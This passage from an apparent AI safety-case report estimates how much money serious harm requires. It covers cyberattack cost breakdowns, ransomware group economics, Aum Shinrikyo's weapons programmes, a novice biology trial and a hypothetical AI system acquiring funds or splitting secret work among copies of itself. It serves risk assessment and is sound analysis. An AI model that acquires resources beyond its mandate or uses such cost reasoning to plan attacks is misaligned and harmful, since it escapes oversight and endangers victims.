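Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same effect in a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, which had seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be very hard to reach for judgements about the future.

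These figures depend on the doubts about each route being independent. Without that assumption, confidence that all twenty routes are closed could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, and the upper end is realistic if the routes share a bottleneck. For example, if all twenty required a rented server, finding that the system reliably failed to rent one would rule them all out.

Developers are advised to test the easiest risk models first so that they don't have to test them all. A risk model is a combination of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target, and by "easiest" Goemans and colleagues mean the one that requires the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system that can't help even with that one is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This works better for skill than for money. A system that fails an easy exercise will probably fail a hard one, but an attack that takes little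 skill may need a hundred paid callers, and one that takes great skill may cost almost nothing. A developer who relied on the system's lack of resources would have to rank the risk models again by how much money they require.

Barrett and colleagues also drew up a checklist of defeaters for safety claims. It includes whether the developer has allowed for attackers with few resources, and whether anyone has looked beyond the risks that come to mind first. To address the second problem, they suggest including at least one threat that "nobody is talking about in the literature". Goemans and colleagues list another defeater, that governments may keep some methods of attack secret. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators read a "risk case", which argues against the system, alongside each safety case. A cheap attack that somebody has already carried out would be obvious evidence for a risk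 case.

These arguments can show that a developer has not established that R is high, but not that R is low. Taken strictly, they would also rule out the claim that a pocket calculator can't cause a billion-dollar loss, since nobody has listed every route by which it might. People are confident about the calculator because they understand its limits in general. A developer who argues from the resources required would need a comparable general reason to think that no serious harm is possible below a certain sum. A critic who wants to show that modest sums suffice has to name a route, estimate its cost and show that it still works. The natural candidates are past attacks that did great damage for little money.

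### Small losses added together

Many smaller losses can add up to a billion dollars of damage. The table shows how many victims this would take at different losses per victim, and the most an attacker with $100,000 could spend on each.

| Loss per victim | Victims needed for $1 billion | Spending per victim on a $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $0.10 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $1 |
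| $100,000 | 10,000 | $10 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | $100 |
| $50 million | 20 | $5,000 |

The spending has to cover failed attempts too. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a budget of $10 per victim allows ten cents per attempt. So a small budget is enough only if attempts are almost free or the losses are large.

An attacker who makes a profit can get round this limit by reinvesting. If the money doubled every month, $1,000 would grow to about $1 million in ten months. Rival criminals, banks' checks and a shortage of new victims presumably stop the growth well before then, since thousands of criminals already have $1,000 and few of them become millionaires in a year.

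Victims can also lose far more than the attacker gains. The 2017 WannaCry attack locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). An estimate of harm based on the criminals' income would have been too low by a factor of about 16,000.

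Whether many losses count as one harm depends on what connects them. California's law requires a single incident, and a court could easily treat WannaCry as one because a single self-spreading program caused all the losses in one outbreak. Separate frauds would be harder to describe that way, even if the criminals all used the same AI model.

Clymer and colleagues use a broader definition, under which AI systems cause a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely to happen without their direct involvement. They also assess a developer's AI instances together, so losses spread over many users could be added into one total, though only the losses due to AI would count. If criminals using AI took $5 billion, and would have taken $4.5 billion without it, the system's share would be $500 million.

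An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, claims that cyberattacks involving AI already cause far more than $20 billion in total losses worldwide each year, a level the expert treats as catastrophic. If the average loss were $100,000, reaching $20 billion would take 200,000 attacks a year, or about 550 a day. The expert gives no source for the total, and some of the attacks would have happened without AI.

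Adding losses together also hides how well people can absorb them. The same group of comments includes a comparison with earthquakes, whose cost is significant but "normalised". Firms can insure against small, steady losses, but a billion dollars lost in one day by the hospitals of one region would be harder to absorb. Goemans and colleagues' safety case depends on the claim that individually acceptable risks do not become unacceptable in total, and they expect developers to support it with outside assessments. A developer who counts each theft separately would need to defend that choice in a similar way.

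### Costs that fall with technology

Serious harm may become cheaper, even if it is expensive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He thinks that banning physics would not have worked for long, because others would have rediscovered the method, and that people with all sorts of motives would have destroyed many cities.

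Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no world authority can solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which is far worse than a catastrophe as this report uses the term.

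Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million belongs to this group, a thousand people able to build a weapon would probably include none who wanted to use it this way, but a hundred million would include about a hundred. Cheaper technology raises N, the number of groups that could afford an attempt in the earlier argument from rarity, without making anyone more violent.

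A weapon that does less damage has to be easier to make to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could make one bulky nuclear device in a year, and most cities might well survive. If the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. He also describes a vulnerability in which a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary motives such as money or convenience. His example is a worse version of global warming, in which slight harms add up as small thefts do.

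Nick Bostrom does not argue that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He calls it an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calls its rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and argues that many debates about risks to humanity turn on which of the two is right. He also points out that energy accounts for little of the cost of nuclear weapons. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but a later American bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne. The nuclear material is still expensive for a newcomer, but another kind of weapon might not need anything so hard to get.

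In the notes, Nielsen also responds to the argument from rarity by saying that people seldom find dangerous weapons by chance. They use a better understanding of nature to direct the search, so past failures are weak evidence of what will happen once that understanding exists.

This argument's weakness for a one-year safety case is that it gives no date or price. Bostrom's vulnerabilities can also close again when protection becomes affordable. The hypothesis is a good reason not to treat an old estimate of R as permanent, but it doesn't show that R is low now.

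### Minor targets worth attacking

In their work on cybercrime, Murphy and Stone make a more specific claim about falling costs. They describe "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, employ few security staff and fix flaws slowly. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone think many such firms have escaped serious attack because skilled attackers were scarce and attacking a small firm was not worth the labour and the risk of arrest.

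An attack on a particular firm pays if

p × v > c

where v is what the attacker would earn from a success, and p and c are the chance of success and the cost of an attempt, as before. Suppose that a specialist on $100 an hour needs two days, so that c is $1,600, and succeeds one time in twenty. The target has to be worth more than $32,000. If an AI agent does the same work for $20 with the same success rate, any target worth more than $400 is worth attacking. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a fall in c can expose firms that nobody bothered with before.

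Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, develop this into a general forecast. They describe an attacker who wants money, is short of labour, and lacks a state's special resources. This attacker seeks the largest total profit across many different victims, so they can tolerate frequent failure and don't need agents as good as expert hackers. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets people with little training attempt attacks and makes attackers harder to trace.

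At $100,000 a victim, an attacker would have to succeed against 10,000 firms to reach a billion dollars this way. A shorter route is to find a neglected system inside an important organisation. In 2017 the American credit agency Equifax repaired a known flaw but missed one old application. Intruders took records on about 148 million Americans, and the company paid at least $380 million to compensate users. But Murphy and Stone attribute the theft to Chinese state hackers, so it does not show what an attacker with little money could do.

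*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates attackers by motive. Those who seek profit spread their attacks over poorly defended targets, and the financial system has mostly absorbed such attacks without lasting damage. A state preparing for conflict, or someone who wants disruption, may instead attack the well-defended infrastructure that many AI agents share, because cost hardly deters them. The paper concludes that we can infer little about the worst case from the mild record so far. But these attackers still need enough money to pay for the attack, which a state has and an AI system with the same motive may lack.

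### Defenders with the same tools, and cheap attempts that fail

Defenders can use cheap AI as well. Murphy and Stone report a 2019 finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe that extra investment on both sides favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high, because a fixed program contains a limited number of flaws. A small example shows why. Suppose that a program has twenty flaws, that each side independently finds the same share of them, and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The chance that the attacker holds at least one unrepaired flaw is then:

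- 18% if each side finds 1% of the flaws
- 85% if each finds 10%
- 99.7% if each finds half
- 18% again if each finds 99%

Better tools for everyone could therefore make things worse before making them better. New versions of a program also bring new flaws, which delays the improvement.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie thought it sensible for Anthropic to give its Mythos model first to about 50 organisations, many of them makers of widely used software, because those companies could fix their products before attackers had an equal tool. Early access did less for the makers of medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. The head start may also have been short, since a security company, Aisle, reproduced many of Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper public models.

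The main weakness of the reply from defence is that a patch protects only those who install it, and the firms in the argument about minor targets install patches late. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many computers still didn't have it when the attack came.

Attackers may also have held back for fear of provoking governments, in which case making attacks cheaper might not lead to many more of them. Murphy and Stone doubt this restraint would last, because collective restraint would be harder with more attackers. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. Those accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that they had not meant to cause shortages.

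The other reply is that a low cost per attempt does not guarantee a low cost per success. Schneier and Lie object that Anthropic did not say how often Mythos reports flaws that do not exist. If false reports are common, the labour of checking Mythos's reports could again cost more than the runs. Zhuo and colleagues treat failures as nearly free, which is reasonable for an automated scan but less so for an attempt that alerts the victim or exposes the attacker's tools. The argument also requires that p not fall too far as c falls. In the example above, an AI agent that costs $20 per attempt but succeeds only once in 2,000 attempts needs a target worth more than $40,000, which is more than the human specialist needed.

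## The view that skill and access matter more than money

Cheap attempts often fail because the attacker lacks the skill to make them work or has no access to the target. On a third view, these are the usual obstacles for people who want to do serious harm, and lack of money is a minor one. If so, no single R fits every attacker, because a sum that is enough for an expert may be useless to a beginner.

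### A test for what limits a harm

A harm is resource-gated if its main limit is money, compute and staff, skill-gated if its main limit is know-how, and access-gated if its main limit is entry to a system, material or institution. An analyst can find out which applies by considering an attacker who would probably fail and changing one of these factors at a time.

First multiply the budget by ten and leave skill and access as they were. The extra money may buy more computing, more equipment and more staff, but only staff no more skilled than the attacker already has. If success becomes much likelier, the harm is resource-gated for that attacker. Then put the budget back and raise the skill, say from an amateur's to an experienced professional's. Finally, put the skill back and grant access, such as a working password. If P(b, s, a) is the chance of success with budget b, skill s and access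 a, the test compares P(b, s, a) with each of these:

P(10b, s, a), P(b, s′, a), P(b, s, a′)

When Anthropic used a model to search for software flaws, a budget ten times larger gave a much better chance of finding a very serious one. The task was therefore limited by resources for anyone who had that model, but by skill for someone whose model could never find the flaw. A better model can thus change the limit on a harm from skill to resources.

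The test can also give three negative results. Someone who wants to build a nuclear weapon but has neither a physicist nor enriched uranium gains almost nothing from getting only one. In such cases, two things have to change together.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, came close to running the budget part of the test on AI systems. They measured budgets in tokens, the pieces of text (each about a word or less) that a model reads and writes. On five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, they allowed ten to a thousand times more tokens than testers usually do. They also used results from two cybersecurity tests, a set of 71 puzzles that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a simulated 32-step break-in that allowed up to 100 million.

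Larger budgets substantially improved results on several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity tests. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Money therefore seems to help a system more if it already has some skill. The researchers warn that a flat result is ambiguous, because a model may stop improving when it reaches its limit or when the test's rules restrict it.

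They also found that dividing the token budget among several short attempts helped less on the software and mathematics tasks, where the model works in an environment that keeps its state between steps, than it did on plain questions. An estimate that treats a larger budget as more independent attempts may therefore miss what one long attempt could achieve.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known example of a rich group that lacked skill is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that prepared for war with the state in the early 1990s. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a Japanese government estimate that the sect had assets of over 100 billion yen, about $1 billion. Most of the officials and experts the Senate staff interviewed put its membership at 40,000 to 60,000. Its ministry of science and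 technology reportedly had more than 300 members, some of them skilled scientists.

A billion dollars is also the most that RAND's scale allows for a single top-priority operation by a leading state. The comparison somewhat overstates what the sect could have spent on an operation, because its wealth included a good deal of property and it also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants. But few private groups with violent aims have probably ever been richer.

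Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the sect could not make a weapon capable of mass casualties despite its "impressive resources, dedicated personnel, and high motivation". He infers that a mass-casualty biological attack is much harder than many people had claimed. The sect also planned to make up to 1,000 assault rifles and, according to the police, assigned more than 100 members to the work. Senate staff judged its preparations for conventional war "basically unsuccessful".

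Aum's chemical programme did better. In March 1995 members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 6,252. If 38 or more of those injuries were serious, the attack exceeded the casualty figure in California's law. A study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, drew on interviews with imprisoned members and judged the chemical programme more capable than the subway attack suggested, according to the summary reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. Aum is therefore good evidence that skill limits some weapons much more than others, but it does little to show that a rich group can't cause serious harm.

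A shortage of skill may not explain the biological failure. According to the same summary, the leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept it secret but meant they couldn't draw on other members' skills. The hierarchy also gave money and authority to people badly placed to judge what was being done. Even occasional police pressure disrupted the work. Rosenau thinks a paranoid and fantasy-prone sect may be among the groups least suited to such a project. A better-run group with the same scientists might have got further, and so might an AI system that could divide secret work among copies of itself.

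Richard Danzig, who led the study, instead stressed practical experience. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria in a laboratory takes "a hands-on feel". Good management can't supply that quickly. With evidence from only one group, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

### A laboratory trial with novices

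In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested directly whether an AI model can supply practical skill in biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless tasks chosen to resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but were not taught the laboratory work.

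The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI seems to have helped with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had planned in advance.

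The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. So few participants succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Both forecasts were much too high, although growing cells turned out to be easier than the researchers had expected. These errors are a reason to be cautious about any safety case that relies on experts' impressions of what a beginner can do.

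About 94% of the participants failed the three-part test, although the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. Money and access were therefore not the main obstacles, at least within the time allowed. But the 39 sessions gave participants only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and a group that could pay people for a year might see more of them succeed.

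A group could also recruit many beginners and keep the best ones. At a success rate of 6.6%, twenty people working separately would have about a three in four chance of at least one success. Anyone who succeeded would still be far from having a weapon, because the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. Aum failed despite having far more than twenty people.

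Participants with AI had trouble getting accurate answers to specific questions, particularly when assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Experts may get more from the same models, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

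### Where the work goes in a cyberattack

Rodriguez and colleagues applied their method of counting costs phase by phase to real cyberattacks. Their data came from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches, and from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. They then chose thirteen exceptionally high-impact attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and the Equifax theft, and asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat them.

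For each phase, the experts estimated a range for the days of work and the direct expenses, assuming a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. A second expert checked every case or estimated it separately. The team converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of the total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
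|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Building or adapting the tools | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Getting the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Using a flaw to break in | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installing the tools so that they stay | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Directing them from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

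Building the tools and learning about the target together took more than half of the cost. At $500,000 a year, $206,700 pays for about five months of one specialist's time. The average cost of achieving the final aim is high mostly because of SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation that reached its victims through a software supplier. Without it, the average for that phase falls to $16,500.

Skilled labour accounts for most of these sums, which gives some support to the view that skill matters more than other resources. But the experts assumed a skilled attacker, so the study can't show how a beginner with the same budget would do. All thirteen attacks got far enough to cause or threaten great damage, and failed attacks might have had other bottlenecks, such as getting in at all. The money figures rest on a small number of cases and on a salary that few criminals can expect, so the shares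 are probably more reliable.

### The test applied to six cases

The table's answers are judgements about whether each change would have made success much more likely. The exception is the first budget figure, which follows from Anthropic's results. The fraud case describes a general type of fraud.

| Case | Ten times the budget | More skill | More access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a very serious flaw with Anthropic's model on $2,000 | Yes, from 9.5% to 63% | Probably, with a better model | No, the software was already to hand | Resources |
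| Stealing a large total through fraud that takes hours per victim | Yes, more staff can reach more victims | Somewhat | Little | Resources |
| Aum's biological programme | Probably not | Probably | Perhaps, since dangerous strains are hard to get | Skill |
| The core tasks in the laboratory trial | Unlikely, except by buying time | Yes | No, participants had a laboratory | Skill |
| Aum's attempt to buy a nuclear weapon | Probably not | Little | Yes | Access |
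| The theft of Equifax's records | Little, for state hackers | Little | Yes, the intruders needed the one unrepaired application | Access |

Whether skill, access or money limits an attack depends on who the attacker is. If the Equifax intruders were state hackers, they already had money and skill. An amateur facing the same unpatched application might have been limited by skill. A harm can therefore be skill-gated for some attackers and not others, and a safety case that relies on skill as a barrier has to specify which attackers it covers.

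### Whether money can buy skill and access

The main objection to this view is that skill and access have prices. An attacker who can't write a tool can buy one or hire somebody who can. If that is always possible, a skill-gated harm is only a resource-gated harm with a larger budget:

cost for a beginner = cost for an expert + price of the expertise

This is hard to see in the test because the attacker isn't allowed to spend the extra money on better people. Without that rule, Aum looks like a group that spent its money badly.

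In cybercrime the objection is largely right. Crowdfense, the company that buys flaws, has reportedly offered millions of dollars for the finished work of skilled people. Its customers presumably pay more than it pays its sellers, and a criminal may not be able to buy from it. Tools that many people buy, like RAND's $180 cable, cost far less. The experts' $500,000 a year is roughly what it costs to hire someone with the skill, and organised criminal groups do employ people on regular wages.

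Money can attract people in biology and chemistry too. Aum's chief chemist reportedly joined because the sect had better research facilities than his university. But the sect could not buy everything it wanted. It tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers in the autumn of 1994. It also failed to get a nuclear weapon. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American research institute, Aum sought a meeting with Russia's minister of atomic energy to buy one, but he refused to meet. Aum also reportedly paid a senior Russian security official $500,000 to $1 million between 1991 and 1995, for unexplained reasons.

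Daly, Parachini and Rosenau conclude in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* that large resources, even with a state's protection, do not guarantee that a group will obtain nuclear material. They found that Russian officials were less corrupt, and Russian materials better guarded, than many Western analysts had alleged. Even sophisticated terrorists looking for nuclear material fell for scams. A buyer who lacks the skill to make something may also lack the skill to recognise a fake, and is unlikely to report the fraud to the police. The price of illegal expertise should therefore include worthless purchases. If one seller in five is honest and the buyer can't tell which, a genuine purchase will cost on average five times what each seller charges.

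Whether money can buy a skill seems to depend largely on whether the skill can be separated from the person who has it. A working attack on a program is a program, so its author can sell copies without meeting the people who use them. Practical skill at growing bacteria can't be copied this way, so the buyer has to hire the person, who may refuse, talk to the police, or turn out to be less good than promised. Access varies in a similar way. A criminal can sell a stolen password to a stranger, but a guarded store of uranium has few possible sellers, and each has much to lose.

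The view that skill and access matter more than money is therefore much more convincing for nuclear and biological weapons than for cyberattacks and fraud. Because one cheap route is enough to lower R, this does little to support the acquisition-based claim unless the cheap computer-based routes can't cause serious harm.

### What this means for a safety case

If the resources required depend on the attacker, R should be written R(s, a), the least that suffices for someone with skill s and access a. The acquisition-based claim then becomes:

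A < R(s, a)

Here A is the most that the AI system could gather, and s and a must be the combined skill and access of the system and anyone working with it. For a skill-gated harm, R is enormous or infinite below some level of skill and may be quite small above it.

Past failures are easy to misread for this reason. Aum's failure with about $1 billion in assets shows at most that the money was not enough for a group with its skill and organisation, not that a biological weapon costs more than $1 billion. Suppose that an expert could cause some harm for $200,000, and that a group of beginners spent $10 million and failed. A developer who set R at more than $10 million would set it at least fifty times too high for a system with an expert's skill. Once a model supplies the missing skill, lack of money prevents the harm only if the model can't raise $200,000 and its user doesn't have it.

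Ordinary inability arguments deal with skill directly. In one example of a dangerous outcome from the template by Goemans and colleagues, the system lets a technical person with no security expertise work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, one level up. The developer tests for that rise in skill, and the example does not involve the attacker's budget. A developer who wants to rely on resources would have to test skill first, since only that test can show which R applies.

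Models have gained this kind of skill quickly in cybersecurity. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for a 2025 paper, and it solved 11 of 50 security exercises, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in only about 6% of attempts to exploit flaws, often failing because it fell back on generic strategies. McFadyen and colleagues report that by spring 2026 a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. The tests differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but a developer who judged in early 2025 that such attacks were limited by skill would have had to revise that judgement within about a year.

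The laboratory trial gives some reason to expect slower change where the skill is manual. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models trained for biology make fewer mistakes, users will get better at prompting, and AI may be connected to equipment that automates laboratory work. If automation removed the need for manual skill, an AI system could carry out laboratory work that the models of 2025 could only describe.

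An AI system's access also depends on what customers allow. A company that gives an AI agent the passwords to its payment system gives it what an outside criminal would have to steal or buy. A developer who relies on an access gate would therefore need to know what each customer lets the system reach, and customers can change those permissions without telling the developer.

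## What large cyber operations have cost

Skill is easier to buy in computing than in biology, so the budgets of past cyber operations should give a fair idea of what an attacker would have to spend. The relevant levels on RAND's scale are OC3 (budgets of up to $1 million), OC4 (up to $10 million) and OC5 (up to $1 billion). RAND notes that the names of the levels, such as "cybercrime syndicates" for OC3, are only examples and that the definitions take precedence. A criminal syndicate that spends $5 million on one operation therefore has an OC4 budget.

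### What states spend

RAND collected some of the few public figures on national spending. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and a further $2.6 billion to training. North Korea allegedly spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

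These sums pay for permanent organisations that carry out many operations, so they are mostly fixed costs. About two fifths of the American total was spent on training. A single attacker would not need an organisation large enough to spy worldwide.

The North Korean figure is the most useful, because the country is poor and still attacks targets far abroad. If each operation cost RAND's ceiling for its level, North Korea's alleged budget would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations but not for a single OC5 operation, at $1 billion. North Korea may be unable to carry out OC5 operations, or it may spread the cost over several years and reuse tools and access it already has. RAND says even the most advanced states rarely carry out OC5 operations, because each needs a dedicated team to adapt its research to one target.

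Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known act of sabotage by computer. It damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has published a budget for it, so any cost figure is an outsider's estimate. An estimate that covers only the programmers' time will be far lower than one that also includes the spying that revealed how the plant worked and the equipment for testing the worm. The higher estimate is the better guide to what the operation would cost anyone without a state's resources. The harm is also hard to express in money, since the worm mainly delayed a nuclear programme.

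A rough figure for the SolarWinds espionage operation follows from the averages in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which the final phase of thirteen attacks cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds. If both averages cover all the attacks, the final phase of SolarWinds alone cost about $6.6 million:

13 × $525,000 − 12 × $16,500 ≈ $6.6 million

This is about thirteen years of one person's work at the study's rate of $500,000 a year for a specialist, and it puts SolarWinds at OC4.

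The other twelve attacks seem to have been much cheaper. The six earlier phases cost about $312,000 on average, so an average attack on the list would cost roughly $330,000 to repeat, well within OC3. But this estimate is for a specialist who knows the attack can work, and it excludes earlier failed attempts.

### Contractors, gangs and a central bank

States also buy hacking from private companies. In February 2024, internal files leaked from I-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to government agencies. They included contracts and conversations in which employees complained about low pay. A contract price may be low because the company's other customers share the fixed cost of training staff and building tools. The price is a good estimate of R for a customer the company is willing to serve. A foreign criminal or an AI system acting on its own could not count on being served,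 since I-Soon depended on the goodwill of the Chinese authorities.

Similar records exist for Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal gang that used ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Somebody leaked its internal messages after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The messages showed that Conti was run much like an ordinary firm, with managers and salaried staff. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places Conti's campaigns in a tier of $1 million to $10 million. That tier measures financial capacity, meaning what an attacker can acquire, and not the infrastructure it already controls. RAND's budgets are for one operation, so Conti could have had the money of an OC4 attacker and still have run a series of OC3 operations.

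A single victim can also be worth more to thieves than hundreds of ordinary ones. In February 2016 thieves tried to take $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, according to *A systematic literature review on insider threats* (2022). Most of the transfers failed, but the thieves got part of the money. American prosecutors later blamed hackers working for North Korea. The $1 billion was more than North Korea's entire alleged cyber budget. Even if preparation had cost the full $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, the thieves would have spent only 1% of what they tried to steal.

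If all the transfers had gone through, the theft alone would have been a serious harm. Banks stopped the payments, and as far as anyone knows, the thieves did not fail for lack of money. The useful question about a repeat is therefore how much the chance of success would rise with better preparation or more attempts at other banks.

### The accounts of a ransomware group

Ransomware is the only large cyber operation for which researchers have published a full set of estimates, from the number of attackers to the victims' losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, models nine kinds of cyberattack. Its worked example is an OC3 group of about ten people with about $1 million. The group rents its ransomware from a larger gang and attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees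 and $10 million to $50 million in revenue.

The model multiplies four factors:

annual loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

For a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, the most likely values give

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

| Factor | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
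| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Most likely values of 50% to 90% for each of nine stages |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The $102 million covers one narrow type of ransomware attack, and most ransomware losses fall outside it. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminal customers of ransomware makers and assume that some 200 of them are ten-person groups. They then keep only the groups that attack firms of this size, both lock and steal the data, and enter through a software flaw, which leaves about ten.

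Murray and colleagues estimate that a ten-person ransomware group's attack rate is limited by staff time and hardly at all by money. Equipment and software cost only some thousands of dollars a month, and the ransomware's owner takes about 20% of each ransom instead of a fee in advance. They assume that half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, an average of 4.25 working days per attempt. If six people carry out attacks while four handle tools and other support, the group could make about six attempts a week. They halve this to allow for waiting and poor coordination, which gives about 150 a year. Two other methods give 350 and 400, and they settle on 200.

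Ransomware criminals typically spent less than 24 hours inside a network in 2023, down from 4.5 days in 2022, according to figures from the security company Secureworks cited by Murray and colleagues. Because the break-ins are so short, most of the running cost is the wages of people looking for the next victim.

The chance of success is low because all nine stages have to work. Each stage has a most likely success probability of between 50% and 90%, but multiplied together they come to 6.4%. Raising each probability by a tenth of its value, say from 50% to 55%, would increase the overall chance of success to about 15% and more than double the losses.

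### Loss against wages

Dividing $102 million by ten gives a loss of about $10.2 million a year for each group. To estimate what a group costs to run, Murray and colleagues put an expert's pay in Russia at about $30,000 a year, or $300,000 for ten people. They also cite a projection that some ransomware groups spend $100,000 a month on wages, servers and services, or $1.2 million a year, though they doubt how well it fits because its source does not give the groups' sizes.

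| | Wages only | All running costs, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the group for a year | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| Cost per attempt | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Cost per successful attack | $23,000 | $94,000 |
| Victims' loss for each dollar spent | $34 | $8.50 |

The group gets much less than its victims lose. With 12.8 successful attacks a year and an average ransom of $165,000, it takes in $2.1 million a year. After paying the ransomware's owner, it keeps about $1.7 million, which is enough to cover either estimate of its costs.

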